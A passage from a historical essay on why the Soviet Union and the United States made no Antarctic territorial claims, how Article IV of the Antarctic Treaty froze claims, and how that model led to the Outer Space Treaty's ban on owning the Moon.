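The Soviet Union therefore argued in the memorandum that international practice required all interested countries to discuss the regime for an area of international significance, so it could not "recognize as legal any decision" taken without Soviet participation. It was ready to consider any proposal on how to hold the discussion or what the regime should be.

American analysts later summarised the Soviet notes of 1939 and 1950 as refusing to recognise any territorial claims and reserving Soviet rights. This summary goes further than the wording of the memorandum. The Soviet government demanded a part in the decision and gave historical reasons for it, but it did not name any land as Soviet or expressly reject any of the seven existing claims. Either a division of the continent in which Moscow took part or an arrangement without any owners would have been consistent with the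 memorandum.

Soviet jurists built a legal case around the document. Toma, who surveyed their work, found that S. V. Molodtsov, B. V. Kostritsin and V. Durdenevsky all treated the Geographical Society's resolution as a direct forerunner of the memorandum, and so gave the resolution more weight than a learned society's vote would normally have. The case also depended on the Soviet Union having inherited any rights the tsars had acquired. On this, Toma cites the ordinary legal rule that a state's rights survive a change of government.

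Others used the language of anti-imperialism. In October 1949 S. Mikhailov published "Imperialist Struggle for the Antarctic" in a Soviet economics journal. The two arguments fit together awkwardly, because the Soviet Union was condemning a scramble for territory while citing an imperial navy's voyage as grounds for its own right to be consulted.

Western observers doubted that Moscow cared much about the continent. The Spectator suggested that the Soviet government would think the memorandum well worth the trouble if it caused friction and distracted attention from more important events.

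### Stations in the Australian sector

The Soviet Union could not immediately follow the memorandum with an expedition. Sokratova and Savatyugin report that the main obstacle was a lack of icebreaking ships that ran on liquid fuel, and that the Arctic fleet did not receive two suitable vessels, the *Ob* and the *Lena*, until 1954. That December the president of the Academy of Sciences, two ministers and the acting head of the weather service wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, to propose an expedition. It would study weather, geology, ice and the ocean, search for new whaling grounds, and give Soviet pilots practice flying at high southern latitudes. The Council of Ministers approved the expedition on 13 July 1955.

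The main Soviet base, Mirny, opened on the coast on 13 February 1956. Pionerskaya followed in May, 375 kilometres inland, and Oazis in October, in an ice-free area called the Bunger Hills. Soviet teams then travelled further inland by tractor train and established Komsomolskaya in November 1957 and Vostok, near the South Geomagnetic Pole, in December. All five stations were in the sector Australia claimed. When the Soviets announced they would build there, Australia hastily issued an "invitation", which they ignored. Soviet ships called at Australian and New Zealand ports in 1956, but the two governments barely tolerated the visits, according to *The reluctant hosts* (2009).

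Lukin thinks the Soviet Union went to Antarctica to counter the seven countries' unilateral claims. He says many Russian specialists believe it went only to take part in the IGY, with which the stations are usually associated. But when the Academy set the expedition's main aims in November 1955, it did not mention preparing for the IGY. Lukin also gives a mundane reason for this omission: the Soviet application to join the international body running the programme was still pending. The letter to Khrushchev had recommended combining the expedition with the IGY.

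Sokratova and Savatyugin connect the stations to effective occupation, which they describe as a widely used legal idea that the United States was applying. The Soviet Union therefore had to become active on the continent itself, and research was the most effective way to establish a presence. On this account, the stations gave Moscow the kind of evidence Secretary Hughes had said a territorial title required.

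Soviet expeditions also performed some of the older rituals of claiming territory. The CIA's *Soviet Interests in Antarctica* (1955), a draft brief that describes events of 1956 despite its catalogue date, records four ceremonial flag-raisings and two more places where Soviet scientists left documents in cairns marked with flags. In March 1956 the chairman of the Academy's council on Antarctic research stressed Russia's discovery of the continent, its strategic importance and the Soviet rejection of sector claims. He also insisted on a Soviet voice in any international division of Antarctica. Anyone who later wanted to argue that Moscow had been preparing a claim could have cited all of this, much as American officials cited Ellsworth's flights.

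### The American estimate of February 1958

American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a claim but would probably not make one. They explained why in Special National Intelligence Estimate 11-3-58, the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958), completed on 11 February. Washington was considering calling a conference, with or without claiming the unclaimed sector, and the analysts had to predict how Moscow would respond to each option.

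They judged that the effort in Antarctica was bigger than Soviet economic, political and direct military interests required, and that collecting scientific data was a major purpose. They had no evidence of current Soviet military interest in Antarctica beyond the possible value of the data, and they did not expect minerals or whales to decide Soviet policy. Moscow also seemed to believe that its prestige required a position there at least equal to any other country's.

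A Soviet claim would have interfered with these aims. In the Australian sector, where the Soviets were working without trouble, a claim would have immediately started a dispute with Australia and perhaps with others. A claim in the unclaimed sector would also have upset the existing harmony. The Soviet Union had no basis for a claim there through discovery, exploration or occupation, although it planned to explore that coast during the year.

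Making no claim had advantages. Claiming one area would have implied a limit to where the Soviet Union could operate, but by reserving all its rights, it could work anywhere and adapt to its needs. It could stay out of disputes among the other countries or exploit them. It could also present itself as a major power with a considerable interest in Antarctica "but no territorial aspirations".

American analysts inferred these Soviet motives from diplomatic notes, public statements and the movements of expeditions. They quoted no internal Soviet document that gave these reasons. Their reasoning also resembles the policy Eisenhower had followed since 1954, so they may have attributed their own government's thinking to Moscow. They could still be right, because the two powers were in similar positions. Neither had announced a claim, and both were active in territory that other countries claimed.

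### If Washington claimed first, and if it did not

The analysts expected the Soviet Union to see any American claim as an attempt to strengthen the American position in Antarctica and to reduce or end Soviet activity there. They thought Moscow would almost certainly refuse to recognise the claim, denounce it as imperialism and reserve its own rights. It might also make a formal claim to gain the status of a claimant, covering at least everything its expeditions had explored, but the analysts thought this less likely than continued abstention.

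An American claim would also have hurt the chances of a successful conference. The Soviet Union would probably have stayed away, since attending might have looked like acceptance of the American claim and the other seven. It would almost certainly have refused to attend a conference meant to freeze claims, because it would then have been the only large power left without one. It would more likely have proposed a United Nations discussion on the principle that nobody's claims counted, and it could have expected support there from Asian and African countries, particularly India.

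The analysts thought that the Soviet Union would probably attend a conference if the United States called one without making a claim. It might accept the proposal as sincere and conclude that the West no longer thought it could ignore Soviet interests. They were less sure that it would join a permanent regime. The Soviet Union would insist on equal status with the seven claimants, and would probably try to have all claims nullified rather than have one of its own recognized. It would also want unanimous decisions, although it might give up a veto if the regime could not control Soviet operations.

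Access was unlikely to be a problem, because any such regime would give every country freedom of access. If the others set up a regime without the Soviet Union, Moscow would probably ignore it and keep its bases, as it had done despite Australia's claim. The analysts added that Soviet leaders would decide with wider East–West negotiations in mind, and might call a conference themselves if they learned what Washington was discussing.

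Events tested only half of these predictions. The United States issued its invitation in May 1958 without making a claim, so nobody knows whether an American claim would have led to a Soviet one. The Soviet Union accepted the invitation in June. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* reports that Soviet delegates at the 1959 negotiations opposed the draft article that froze the legal position on claims. This fits the expectation that Moscow would resist protecting other countries' claims.

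### What the archives confirm

Irina Gan has done much of the archival work in English. Her thesis, *Red Antarctic*, uses Russian and Australian records, most of which no one had examined before, and concludes that from the day they set foot on the continent, the Soviets had no intention of leaving. This confirms one of the estimate's firmer judgments, that they would stay after the IGY. Gan also finds that the American plan to settle the Antarctic question without them strengthened their resolve to get a foothold, which agrees with the memorandum and with Lukin. Her paper *Will the Russians abandon Mirny to the penguins after 1959* finds that the Soviet Union consistently responded positively to proposals for continued scientific collaboration.

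*Soviet Antarctic plans after the International Geophysical Year* (Gan, 2009) shows that the Soviet government tried to curtail its Antarctic research in the last months of the IGY, while it was reconsidering policy. American analysts had thought that Soviet activity might well grow after 1958. Gan contrasts the political outlook of Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers, with the scientific outlook of Mikhail Somov, who had led the first Soviet Antarctic expedition. Somov softened the cuts somewhat, and national prestige was one thing politicians and scientists could agree on.

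The Soviet government's wish to cut its stations is only weak evidence that it was not about to claim land based on occupying it. Eisenhower was also trying to save money on stations in June 1957, when he approved a policy of announcing a claim.

The most important question for judging Soviet restraint is whether any official proposed a claim and lost the argument, and it remains open. The letter, decree and research programme that Lukin describes concern expeditions, and the dispute between the political and scientific outlooks was about the scale of research. The Soviet Union could have announced a claim and must have known it, at least once it had stations. But the test of restraint used for the American case also requires a live proposal and a refusal, and this evidence shows neither. Perhaps nobody in Moscow ever had to decide against a claim.

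### Weak title, a free hand or anti-colonialism?

Weak legal title is a better explanation for Soviet behaviour before 1956 than after. Moscow could cite a discovery, but its own scholars had just changed the date. It had no people on the continent and, until 1954, no ships suitable for landing them. It therefore had good reason to ask for a seat at a conference instead of claiming a sector. But weak title had not stopped France from claiming Adélie Land by decree, and the Soviet position improved greatly once people were wintering at Mirny and inland. If weak title had been the main obstacle, pressure for a claim should have grown as the stations multiplied. The American analysts saw no sign that Moscow would make one, and they gave lack of title as a reason only in the unclaimed sector.

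The anti-colonial explanation, by contrast, fits what Soviet representatives said publicly better than it fits their legal position. A Soviet claim would have made it harder to denounce Western claims and to win Indian support at the United Nations. These difficulties probably grew in the 1950s as more former colonies became independent. But a government opposed in principle to claiming polar land would not have relied on a tsarist discovery or demanded a say in dividing the continent. Nor would it have kept the Arctic sector it had declared in 1926 while saying that the sector principle did not apply in Antarctica.

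The value of keeping a free hand explains more of the record than weak title or anti-colonial politics does. It explains why the Soviet Union refused to recognise claims both before and after it built its stations, why it built them in another country's sector without asking, and why it resisted freezing everyone's position in 1959. It also explains why the Soviet Union made no claim even after its title improved. It already had access to the land it was using, and sovereignty over part of Antarctica would have weakened its argument for working in the rest. Weak title and anti-colonial politics made a claim even less attractive. This conclusion is inferred from Soviet conduct, and a Politburo paper recommending or rejecting a claim could change it.

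Russia has kept the Soviet position. It makes no claim and recognises none, but it maintains it has a basis of claim. It still runs year-round stations on the continent, including Mirny and Vostok in the sector Australia claims.

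## Why did Washington choose a treaty over a claim in 1958?

On 6 March 1958 the National Security Council dropped the plan to announce an American claim after the International Geophysical Year and decided to seek an agreement on Antarctica that would include the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs asked for a claim at that meeting, and President Eisenhower turned them down. The agreement became the Antarctic Treaty, which lets member governments keep their legal positions on Antarctic land but stops them from strengthening those positions.

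### The departments change places

In 1955 the State and Defense Departments had held the reverse of their 1958 positions. That April the State Department wanted to announce a claim and settle the overlaps with allies one by one, while the Defense Department wanted to keep reserving rights. The Joint Chiefs argued that winter that a claim to the unclaimed sector alone might look like approval of other countries' claims, and that a wider one could start disputes over land of little or no value to the United States. The Defense Department came to favor a claim in April 1957. Dobransky thinks growing fear of a Soviet presence was probably a major reason.

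The State Department moved away from a claim after Paul Daniels became its adviser on Antarctica in September 1957. Reynolds recalled that Daniels wrote his own instructions and had Secretary of State John Foster Dulles approve them. On 10 January 1958, Daniels told the Joint Chiefs that an international regime would avoid the sovereignty question and guarantee access to the whole continent. According to the State Department record, Admiral Arleigh Burke suggested instead that the United States, Australia and New Zealand might jointly assert sovereignty over all the areas they claimed.

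Daniels spent the next few days in secret talks with Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and reported that all three thought a regime without territorial claims was possible. When the two sides met again on 24 January, Robert Murphy of the State Department told the chiefs that the United States could not stop Soviet operations in Antarctica. A regime could at least restrain the Soviets and let Americans monitor them.

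General White asked whether the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning to European powers to stay out of the Western Hemisphere, might apply. Daniels answered that most of Antarctica counted as part of the Eastern Hemisphere. Mansfield Sprague, an assistant secretary of defense, said the basic issue was which arrangement would put the United States in the strongest position against the Soviet Union. Both departments based their arguments on that question. In Dobransky's account of these weeks, nobody proposed giving up a claim for its own sake.

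### The meeting of 6 March

Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant, opened the Council's discussion with a map of the national claims. He then presented the Joint Chiefs' objections to the draft policy, NSC 5804. The Chiefs wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of any administration of Antarctica. They also wanted the United States to claim, as soon as possible, the unclaimed sector and the parts of other countries' sectors where it had rights and interests.

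Dulles spoke next. According to the top-secret minutes (National Security Council, 1958), he had a "natural sympathy" with the chiefs and had held their position himself when the government began rewriting the policy. He gave three reasons for changing his mind. First, most of the other countries would not support an attempt to exclude the Soviet Union. Second, he saw no way to push the Soviets out of Antarctica without force. Third, a wide American claim would immediately set off conflicting claims and probably would not bring the United States much closer to its objectives.

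Dulles now thought that a regime demilitarising the whole area would satisfy those objectives. Australia was worried about military bases there, and he thought the United States should be too, looking ahead twenty years or more. He expected the most trouble from Chile and Argentina because of their quarrel with Britain, and suggested that the regime might have to leave out the tip of the Palmer Peninsula, where the three countries' claims overlapped.

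Burke, standing in for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, based his case mostly on distrust. He cited unhappy American experiences negotiating with the Russians, and argued that the allies might not share American views, as a recent British leak had shown. He warned that Moscow could twist the proposal for propaganda and suggest applying the same scheme to other parts of the world. He also thought the Soviet claim very weak, since Bellingshausen had sailed round the continent but never landed.

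Dulles had warned that the Soviets might set up a base and that only force could then remove them. Eisenhower pointed out that Admiral Burke had not addressed this. According to the minutes, Burke replied that he doubted bases in the Antarctic were practicable, though Dobransky writes that he had no response. Burke may have meant military bases. Even so, his reply was odd, because in January he had worried about how much the navy was spending at its McMurdo base. It also did not answer Eisenhower's point, because Soviet teams were already living on the continent.

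Donald Quarles, the acting Secretary of Defense, did not back the chiefs. He said everyone would like to exclude the Soviet Union but agreed that it couldn't be done. He approved of the plan to reach agreement with the friendly claimants first and approach Moscow afterwards. He doubted that the Soviets would accept the terms, and if they refused, the chiefs would have little to fear. But he wanted the United States to have its claims ready to proclaim, even if it made none. The minutes record general agreement on that.

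Quarles also insisted on an agreement that the United States could enforce, which would be expensive. Dulles replied that the expense might come in 25 years. He said that nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it, and that Antarctica might also turn out to have considerable military uses. Eisenhower predicted that inspection would be a very tough problem. The Council then adopted the paper with a footnote that allowed part of the continent to be left out, and Eisenhower approved it as NSC 5804/1.

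### Why the chiefs lost

Dulles was answering two proposals, one to exclude the Soviets from Antarctica and one to claim territory there. His reason for not trying to exclude them was that only force could remove them. This did not rule out a claim, since the United States could have claimed land and tolerated Soviet stations on it, as Australia was doing. The case against a claim was that it would provoke rivals and gain little. If the main aim was to keep military bases off the whole continent, an agreement with the Soviet Union might achieve that, while owning part of the continent would not have kept bases off the rest.

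Cutler had already written in April 1957 that "the Soviets can be denied access to the Antarctic continent only by force", and the Council still approved a future claim that June. By March 1958, however, Soviet teams had pushed far inland, and three of the claimant states had told Daniels that they could accept a regime without an American claim. In 1957 the same three had seemed to want the United States to take the unclaimed sector.

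A treaty that preserved American rights everywhere in Antarctica also spared officials from deciding what to claim and which allies to upset, a choice they had avoided for years. Muntean lists the difficulty of that choice among the reasons Washington made no claim in 1958.

The minutes give little support to Muntean's view that the decision reaffirmed Hughes's rule. Nobody mentions the rule, and a council that believed in it would be unlikely to have agreed to prepare a claim. Dobransky's view of the regime as a way of delaying claims fits the meeting better. In a telegram of 15 February, the State Department had similarly told American embassies that the arrangement would not be permanent and that the United States could still make a claim at any time.

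Still, unlike Eisenhower's earlier postponements, this decision was a kind of refusal. His military advisers had asked for a claim as soon as possible, but he approved a policy that set no date for one.

### Sixty meetings and a conference

NSC 5804/1 set out what the United States wanted from Antarctica without owning it. Muntean quotes its aims:

- no military use of the continent
- freedom of scientific investigation for all countries
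- guaranteed access for everyone under uniform rules
- equal rules for any future development of resources
- joint administration by the countries directly concerned, for peaceful purposes only
- a relationship with the United Nations that would help with the rest

The United States sent its invitation on 2 May 1958 to the seven claimant states and to Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union, which had all taken part in the Antarctic programme of the IGY. The next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, said that he did not want the continent "to become an object of political conflict". But Reynolds called the invitation itself the strongest assertion of American rights in Antarctica for many years. Muntean quotes an American document on inviting the Soviet Union, which said that "failure to invite them would not cause them to leave".

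All eleven countries accepted the invitation. Their representatives and the Americans then held 60 confidential meetings over about sixteen months to narrow their differences before the conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959.

By then the American position on Soviet membership had reversed. A Department of State position paper for the delegation advised the United States not to sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants did. It also listed what the treaty had to contain, including peaceful use only, an American right to inspect all activities, freedom of research and a freeze on the legal position of claims. The delegation should press for other provisions but could give them up, including compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice over disputes that the parties could not settle themselves.

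Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that, as the conference began, Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov genially echoed Secretary of State Christian Herter's hope of keeping Antarctica out of political conflict. The magazine attributed the rare unanimity partly to the hopeless muddle of the territorial claims.

The Soviet Union did not get everything it asked for. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, records that the Soviets tried to add countries to the conference and that Poland sought a seat, but the conference stayed at twelve countries. The Soviets had supported a Polish expedition and planned to hand Poland their base in the Bunger Hills. Soviet delegates also opposed the draft article that froze the status of territorial claims, but it stayed in the treaty.

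The Soviets did better on other points. The United States and Britain wanted some form of compulsory adjudication, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused, and the treaty has none. As an original party, the Soviet Union had the same standing as the claimants. It could also block any amendment, because amendments need the unanimous consent of the original and other active parties. American intelligence had expected Moscow to insist on equal status and to want a veto. Moscow also kept any basis it had for a future claim and could still refuse to recognise other countries' claims.

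The treaty provided only for periodic meetings of the parties, not the joint administration that the Council had discussed in March. It covers everything south of 60°S, including the peninsula, which Dulles had been ready to leave out.

### Article IV

The idea behind the article on claims came from Chile. In 1948, when the United States was proposing a condominium, the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero suggested that countries keep their claims but not enforce them. According to Reynolds, Chile sent Washington a proposal under which the United States would make a claim, and the eight claimants would let one another travel and do research anywhere south of 60 degrees. A commission would consider applications from other countries that wanted to work there. The governments would set aside the question of claims for five to ten years. American officials redrafted the plan many times up to the mid-1950s,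 but the governments never adopted it.

Article IV kept Escudero's standstill but removed its time limit and included the Soviet Union. It also did not require the United States to make a claim first.

The article has two paragraphs. The first protects what each government already had, in three clauses.

Clause 1(a) provides that nothing in the treaty amounts to giving up a claim that a party has already asserted. This protects the seven claimant states, so Argentina, for example, can still regard its sector as Argentine.

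Clause 1(b) likewise preserves any "basis of claim", whether it comes from a government's own activities, those of its citizens, or something else. This was the clause that mattered most to the United States and the Soviet Union, which had long records of exploration but had announced no claims. The treaty left unchanged whatever value Wilkes's sightings and Ellsworth's parachuted notes had as support for an American claim.

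Clause 1(c) protects each party's position on whether it recognises anyone else's claim or basis of claim. Even a government with no territorial ambitions can use it. Japan, for instance, had renounced any Antarctic rights in its 1951 peace treaty but could still refuse to recognise Norway's sector.

In October 1959, Phleger reported in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* that a new French draft of the article omitted clause 1(c). The Americans told the French that the clause was essential. They had accepted wording that protected the claimants, and they expected the same protection for governments that recognised no claims. Without the clause, a claimant might later have argued that the other parties had accepted its title by signing.

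The second paragraph stops anyone from improving these positions. While the treaty is in force, no activity can serve as a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim or create rights of sovereignty, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

While the treaty lasts, effective occupation therefore adds nothing to a title. If occupation still counted, every government would have a reason to build stations to gain territory, and claimants would have to object to each foreign station in their sectors so that their silence didn't later look like consent. The word "denying" makes those objections unnecessary. New Zealand can let the Americans run McMurdo for decades without weakening its own claim or giving them title. The treaty doesn't resolve Burke's worry about building on someone else's lot, but both sides can carry on without resolving it.

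Hayton noted that anything a government did in Antarctica between the end of 1958 and the treaty's entry into force counted fully towards a claim. The informal understanding that work during the IGY would bring no political gains lapsed at the end of 1958, and the treaty came into force only after all twelve signatories had ratified it, on 23 June 1961 according to the Department of State's *Editorial Note*. In February 1960 two American icebreakers forced their way through nearly a thousand miles of ice to Thurston Peninsula, on the coast of the unclaimed sector, and put scientists ashore. No one had landed on that coast before, and the Soviet Union was known to be planning a landing.

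### The Senate vote

After what *Time* called a "prickly debate", the Senate approved the treaty in 1960 by 66 votes to 21, eight votes more than the required two-thirds majority. According to Muntean, opponents doubted that the Soviets would keep the agreement and resented the government's failure to claim at least part of the continent.

The treaty's supporters could point to its text, which bans military activity and, in Article VII, lets the parties inspect one another's stations without warning. The United States had made inspection a condition of signing. Muntean reports that by 2025 governments had carried out more than 60 unannounced inspections, 15 of them American, and none had found a breach of the military ban. This record is reassuring but incomplete, because many stations have never been inspected.

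Although the United States had made no claim, clause 1(b) meant that the Senate was not surrendering any American rights. The opponents still had a point, because the United States could keep its basis of claim but could not use it while it remained in the treaty. Hayton found that the original signatories had no way to leave for the first thirty years. The embassies had heard in February 1958 that the United States could make a claim at any time, but that was no longer true after ratification.

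### How the freeze has held

In 1974, after the treaty countries had begun to discuss mining, the American government considered whether it could exploit Antarctic minerals without other countries' agreement. A committee under Kenneth Rush thought the treaty allowed mining as a peaceful use. But Rush warned President Nixon in *U.S. Policy on Antarctic Mineral Resources* that acting alone would lead the claimant states to reassert their sovereignty and could seriously disrupt the treaty. Every member of the committee except the Federal Energy Office preferred to negotiate international rules. Article IV settles who may claim land but not who may profit from it, and the committee saw that a quarrel over profits could reopen the question of ownership. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining.

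The idea of an American claim never quite disappeared. In *The USA, the Antarctic Treaty, and Territorial Claims*, a navy lawyer's thesis, Hinkley (1988) examined a claim as one of three options, alongside United Nations administration and a modified treaty. He included a sample US claims form in an appendix. He also observed that the United States had worked in Antarctica under the treaty with virtually no impediment except nature.

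President Biden issued the policy memorandum NSM-23 on 17 May 2024, replacing a 1994 directive. In it, the United States again refuses to recognise any sovereignty claim and reserves all its rights throughout the region, consistent with the treaty. *U.S. National Strategy Reinforces Commitment on Antarctic Treaty System* (Bloom and Muntean, 2024) notes that the memorandum does not discuss the American basis of claim but allows for it. Bloom and Muntean, who had both led American delegations to the treaty's meetings, saw no sign that the United States would act on it. In April 2025, Muntean expected Antarctica to figure little in the second Trump administration's plans.

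### What a claim would cost today

At a conference in September 2023, John Negroponte, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled Trump's offer to buy Greenland and asked what would happen if a future president claimed part of Antarctica. The officials on the panel avoided the question. Muntean argues that a claim would cost the United States more than the present arrangement does, leave it with fewer rights, and make Antarctica less stable.

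To claim territory, the United States would first have to leave the Antarctic Treaty, because Article IV forbids new claims. He expects that the seven claimants would then reinforce their claims and that others, such as China, might announce their own. Most countries recognise no Antarctic claim and would oppose an American one. Washington would also again have to choose an area and decide which allies to offend, and it would lose free access to the areas it didn't claim.

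To take possession, the United States would then have to reach and supply the territory, and remove any countries already working there or charge them rent. American ships and aircraft now go to Antarctica through New Zealand and Chile, which have their own claims and might refuse to support a rival's. Argentina and Australia control two of the other three usual departure points and would probably object for the same reason. The third is Cape Town, and Muntean expects South Africa to oppose anything resembling colonisation. The United States is also short of icebreakers.

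Muntean is defending a policy he helped run as the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica for five years, but his practical points are hard to dismiss. The United States has the largest operation on the continent, with 1,399 beds at its stations against 601 for Argentina, the next largest, and it built that operation without owning any land. A claim would risk some of its access to the continent in exchange for title that few governments would accept.

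Some of these drawbacks are much older than the treaty, but others exist because of the 1958 decision. Eisenhower could have announced a claim without breaking any treaty on Antarctica, but a president who wanted to do so now would first have to abandon an agreement that the United States proposed and that gives it access to the whole continent.

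## Why did both powers rule out owning the Moon?

In August 1958, three months after the United States invited eleven countries to negotiate over Antarctica, President Eisenhower approved the National Security Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958), which left open whether a country could own the Moon and other "celestial bodies". By the end of January 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed a treaty that ruled out such ownership for every member.

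### A reserved position, 1958

The Council itself compared space to Antarctica, where American diplomats had been reserving rights since 1934. It reasoned that if governments could agree on what to permit in space, as the United States was proposing for Antarctica, they might avoid or at least postpone questions of sovereignty. The Council didn't want a full legal code yet and expected the rules to grow out of experience.

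The paper was more concerned with Soviet claims than American ones. One reason it gave for sending people into space was that the United States might need its own record of discovery and exploration as a foundation for "the rejection of USSR claims to exclusive sovereignty" over planets that Soviet citizens visited. Its estimates suggested that the Soviets could reach the Moon first. They might fly people around it in 1961 or 1962, and the Americans between 1962 and 1964. A Soviet landing could come any time after 1965, but an American one not before 1968.

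The Council was also interested in space law because it considered reconnaissance satellites critically important, and the United States planned to launch one in late 1959. Such a satellite has to pass over other countries. Every state had sovereignty over the air above its land, but states had not agreed how high that sovereignty reached. Governments had let the scientific satellites of the International Geophysical Year pass without objection, but the Council warned that this implied consent might not extend to other kinds of satellite or last beyond the programme.

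Some officials thought waiting would help. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that no country had protested when Sputnik, the first satellite, crossed its territory in 1957 (Buono, 2025, *The Province of All Mankind*). Other governments had tacitly accepted the launches that followed. Becker saw no reason to rush into a legal code while state practice was moving in the United States' favor.

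### Luna 2 and "ours"

On 13 September 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 2 crashed into the Moon and became the first spacecraft to reach another celestial body. It carried Soviet emblems in two metal spheres, and NASA records that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave Eisenhower a replica when he visited the United States a few days later.

People immediately asked whether the Soviet Union now owned the Moon. Mike Mansfield, the assistant Democratic leader in the US Senate, conceded that the emblems technically gave it a claim, according to The Canberra Times' *Times Past* (2019). But he thought the claim was open to serious question "because nobody is accompanying the flag". Herbert Krueger, who directed an institute of international law in Hamburg, also thought symbolic possession was not enough, and that a claimant had to have been there and be able to keep control. Both views were close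 to the rule that Secretary of State Hughes had applied to the poles in 1924, that a discoverer's ceremony counted only if settlers followed.

The Soviet government did not argue otherwise. The N.Z. Press Association's *No Soviet Claims To Moon* reported that Alexander Topchiev, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told journalists on 14 September that the flight would not lead to any territorial claim. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, had meanwhile printed a cartoon of the Moon, with a hammer and sickle stuck in it, hanging above the Kremlin.

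A questioner at the National Press Club in Washington asked Khrushchev whether the emblem indicated a desire to take possession of the Moon. Khrushchev answered that people who asked such things were thinking in terms of "private capitalist psychology". He said that in his country the idea of "mine" was giving way to "ours". By "ours" he meant all the countries of the world, so he counted the landing as an American achievement too.

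This is hard to take at face value as doctrine, because his government had claimed a sector of the Arctic in 1926 and still held it. But he disclaimed ownership when the Soviet Union was clearly ahead and no other government had promised to do the same. The Soviet Union also gave up little by doing so, since it had no means of putting anyone on the Moon.

American officials seem to have worried more about prestige than about who owned the Moon. In December 1959 the National Aeronautics and Space Council (1959), which advised the president on space, listed the Soviet probe's impact on the Moon among several Soviet firsts that had brought "substantial and enduring gains in Soviet prestige". The council also said that people who had once doubted Soviet statements now tended to believe them.

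The American government was also moving from keeping its options open on ownership to looking for international terms, though it had still not renounced ownership. The National Security Council's *NSC 5918* (1959), a draft dated 17 December, proposed that the United States continue to support the principle that space was freely available for everyone to explore and use peacefully. It also proposed considering whether to assert a right of transit for satellites that carried nothing harmful, and whether international arrangements for celestial bodies might be useful.

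### From a speech to two resolutions

In an address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 1960, Eisenhower proposed that all countries agree that no country could appropriate a celestial body by claiming sovereignty over it, and that nobody would engage in warlike activities there. His model was the Antarctic Treaty, which the twelve governments had signed the previous December. He said they had put a whole continent off limits to military preparations, and that the world could extend the principle to space.

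He also argued for acting quickly, because no country had yet developed vested interests in space or on celestial bodies and agreement would never again be as easy. In Antarctica, by contrast, nine governments already had claims or bases of claim to protect.

On 20 December 1961, the General Assembly declared in Resolution 1721 that outer space and celestial bodies were free for all states to explore and use and were "not subject to national appropriation". Both superpowers voted for it. But they were still competing over what would happen on the Moon. In a September 1962 speech quoted in *Where No Flag Has Gone Before* (Platoff, 1993), President Kennedy vowed that Americans would not see space governed by "a hostile flag of conquest".

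Two years after the first resolution, the Assembly adopted a second, Resolution 1962, on 13 December 1963. It repeated the ban on appropriation and listed the methods the ban covered, in wording that later appeared almost unchanged in the treaty. The Assembly also agreed that a spacecraft would stay under the jurisdiction of the country that launched it, and that states would be liable for damage their spacecraft caused.

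But the Assembly cannot make binding law in this way. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee reminded Americans that states are bound by treaties they join and by customs built up over years of practice. In December 1965 Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Assembly that a treaty on the Moon would be needed within a few years. Buono calls this estimate conservative. Within about six weeks the Soviet Luna 9 landed softly on the Moon and sent back pictures of the surface.

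### Two drafts with the same ban

State Department lawyers now worried that astronauts might land before governments had a binding agreement. They warned in a position paper that claims to territory "would extend existing conflicts beyond the confines of earth" and restrict countries' freedom to reach, study and exploit celestial bodies. On 7 May 1966 President Johnson proposed a treaty. Goldberg sent the Soviet delegation a draft soon afterwards, and by the end of the month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had asked the United Nations to put a space treaty on its agenda. Both sides submitted formal drafts on 16 June.

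Each draft already contained the ban on sovereignty and national appropriation. Goldberg later recalled that the two delegations agreed on 80 percent of the text when talks opened in Geneva on 12 July, mainly because they had copied so much from the earlier resolutions and the Antarctic Treaty.

The two powers did differ over the treaty's scope. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The Americans soon accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with their plans.

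The serious quarrels were about inspection and tracking stations. The United States wanted access at all times to any installation on the Moon, but the Soviets would allow visits only on a reciprocal basis. The Soviets also wanted any country that hosted one power's satellite-tracking station to offer the same facilities to everyone else. Gromyko feared that American allies would shut Soviet engineers out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the United States could not oblige other countries to open their territory, and that a treaty with such a rule might have only two signatories.

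In September the Soviets dropped their demand for equal access to tracking stations, and in return the Americans accepted reciprocity and reasonable notice for visits to each other's bases on the Moon. So the hardest bargaining was over tracking stations on Earth and inspection of bases, and ownership of the Moon caused much less trouble.

The General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously on 19 December 1966. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 27 January 1967, the US Senate approved it 88 to 0 in April, and it came into force on 10 October (Wikipedia, *Outer Space Treaty*).

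### Article II, phrase by phrase

Article II of the treaty, a single sentence, bans states from owning outer space, "including the moon and other celestial bodies". The ban covers the space between bodies as well as their surfaces, so a state can own neither an orbit nor a crater. The treaty doesn't define where outer space begins, so the gap that the National Security Council noticed in 1958 remains.

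Under the article, all of this "is not subject to national appropriation", which means that no state can make any part of it its own. This is stronger than a promise to make no claims for the time being, because it settles the legal status of the place. Lawyers still argue about whether the word "national" leaves room for a company to own land there. But Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and a government that upheld a company's claim to own land would itself come close to appropriating it. There is a separate dispute over who owns material that a company has dug up, which some countries have since tried to settle in their own laws.

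The rest of the sentence lists the methods that do not work. The first is "by claim of sovereignty". A government cannot acquire part of the Moon by announcing a claim to it, as France did with Adélie Land in 1924.

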